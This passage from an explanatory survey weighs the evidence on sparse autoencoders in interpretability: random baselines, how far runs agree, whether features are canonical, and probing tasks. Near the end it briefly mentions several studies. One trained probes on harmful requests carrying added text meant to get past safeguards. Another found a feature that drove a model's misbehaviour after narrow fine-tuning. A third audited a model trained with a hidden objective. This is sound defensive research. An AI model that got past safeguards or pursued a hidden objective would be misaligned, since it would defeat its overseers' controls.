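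Full training has a clearer advantage over the stricter controls. Freezing the dictionary cut the editing score from 0.720 to 0.554. It hardly affected detection by a single unit, but the encoder, which determines when a unit responds, was still trained. Freezing the encoder tests more directly what units detect, and only about 30 percent of units in that control scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Across three layers in two language models, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons of single-unit detection and editing.

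Trained autoencoders learn more than random ones, but on some benchmarks they score only slightly higher, so a good score alone proves little. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Olshausen and Field used a similar control in 1996, comparing their learned dictionary with random patterns to show how much the learning had added.

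### Do repeated training runs agree?

If the data determine a dictionary and training finds it, a second run should find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched each unit in one autoencoder with a unit in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary elements. They counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

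By this standard, the two runs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 units on Pythia-160M, a small language model. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units, two runs shared 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the units in a typical run appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unshared units were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Its closest match in the other run responded to something unrelated. A sensible description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same feature, and any single run misses features that a person would recognise.

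Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies had found over 90 percent agreement between smaller L1 autoencoders on GPT-2. TopK autoencoders recovered known features best but were less consistent between runs on real networks. These two findings are compatible because runs can agree on a wrong answer, such as the diagonal in the earlier example of the image (2, 2).

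In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined what happens as the dictionary grows. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). To test completeness, they inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already had and made its reconstruction worse. Others improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something entirely.

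To test whether features are atomic, Leask et al. (2025) trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary elements of the first. An element for Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. A sparseness penalty should produce such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, with perpendicular directions for colour and shape. If colours and shapes have separate elements, a blue square with strength 1 in each direction needs two active units and has an L1 norm of 2. With a single unit-length "blue square" element, it needs one active unit and has an L1 norm of 1.41. A dictionary with elements for all nine combinations can therefore give a sparser code than one with only the six basic features.

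Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. That is reasonable advice for using an autoencoder as a tool, but following it means no longer claiming that the autoencoder has found the one set of features the network itself uses.

### Edges and concepts

Part of the trouble may come from an assumption that sparse autoencoders took from the study of images. In the Bayesian reading of Olshausen and Field's cost function, the coefficients are statistically independent. This is a tolerable approximation for a small image patch, where the presence of one edge is a fairly weak predictor of which others are present, although contrast makes their strengths vary together.

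Concepts depend on each other much more. A text about Einstein is always about a scientist. The word "lion" always begins with L, so a unit for words beginning with L is prone to the feature absorption described in the previous section. A separate unit for the general concept would require an extra activation every time the specific one appeared, so merging the two concepts lowers the loss.

The loss also treats neighbouring inputs as unrelated. This mattered less for Olshausen and Field, who were looking for patterns smaller than a patch. An autoencoder trained on an image model's activations is meant to find objects and materials that extend over many patches. Mencattini and colleagues point out that shuffling the patches of an image leaves the usual loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't favour one unit that is active across a whole lawn over several that are active on scattered pieces of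 it. They found that the activations of neighbouring patches predict a patch's activations better than those of the same number of random patches from the same image do.

Their alternative splits each code into a smooth part that neighbours share and a local part for things like boundaries. On a real image model, this made the features of all four designs they tested match concepts better, but it also made reconstruction less accurate, mainly in fine spatial detail.

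Language has the same problem over time. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activations for the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's activation. Even 500 unrelated vectors would account for some of that variance, because they span a good part of a space with a few thousand dimensions. Activations also became more complex as a text went on, so a sparse autoencoder that allows the same number of active units at every position may have too few late in a text. Lubana and colleagues argue that similar activations can then have different sets of active units.

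One proposal is to separate the part of an activation that the context predicts from the part that is new, and to require only the new part to be sparse and independent over time. This resembles the inhibition between neighbouring photoreceptors in the fly, which removes what one receptor's signal predicts about another's. Independence may be a better assumption for the new part than for the whole activation.

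### Are the features useful?

People usually learn what a feature means from the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts don't show which similar texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's top examples, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters could rarely tell the missed texts from real examples.

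That is only 6 percent of the features, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. In the largest autoencoders, these exclusions removed 79 percent of all features. The remaining features were less sensitive on average in larger dictionaries.

For image models, Chiaburu and colleagues compared common measures of interpretability with a score they had checked in a user study. The measures did not correlate with that score or with one another, so a researcher could make an autoencoder look good or bad by choosing which measure to report.

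Testing the features on a practical task avoids some of these difficulties. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 such tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder units whose activity differed most between the two classes. If the units represent real concepts, the probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and this advantage should be greatest when training data are poor.

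For each task, the researchers chose the best method on validation data, as a practitioner would, and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average result. Including them also brought no meaningful gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Compared directly with ordinary logistic regression, the probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

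One task was to detect the phrase "living room" and then its equivalents in other languages. The probe had used a unit for mentions of living rooms but also one for scientific equipment. Using only the most relevant unit improved the result slightly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

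Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones with text added to get past a model's safeguards, and tested the probes on new kinds of added text.

- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds.
- A probe on a single autoencoder unit could not fit even the training data.
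- A probe on about 20 units fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds.
- Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap.

An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a real feature or the network has no single feature for harmful intent. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as one tool among others.

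Selecting units because they match a label is also risky, since some of many thousands will match by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, compared 512 very active units with artificial copies that had similar correlations but no link of their own to the labels. When the labels marked film reviews as positive or negative, 129 units beat their copies by enough to pass a test meant to keep false discoveries to 10 percent. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations, but a unit irrelevant to film reviews may matter for something else. The method for making the copies also assumes roughly Gaussian activations, which sparse units do not have.

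Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that probing is the wrong test. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an autoencoder produces candidate concepts without labels. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and see promise in using autoencoders to investigate puzzling behaviour, audit models and suggest hypotheses about data. They used their own autoencoder's units to find that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart.

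In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that misbehaved more generally after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They compared its features before and after that training and found one for a toxic persona that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Changing this feature changed what the model did, which is evidence that the feature is useful and that the network uses it.

However, sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also reveal spurious patterns and labelling errors in their data. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders helped, but searching text by meaning was also a good baseline. The case for using autoencoders for discovery would be stronger if auditors with an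 autoencoder found more than auditors with the best alternative. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered it unclear whether current methods for studying a network's internal mechanisms are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.
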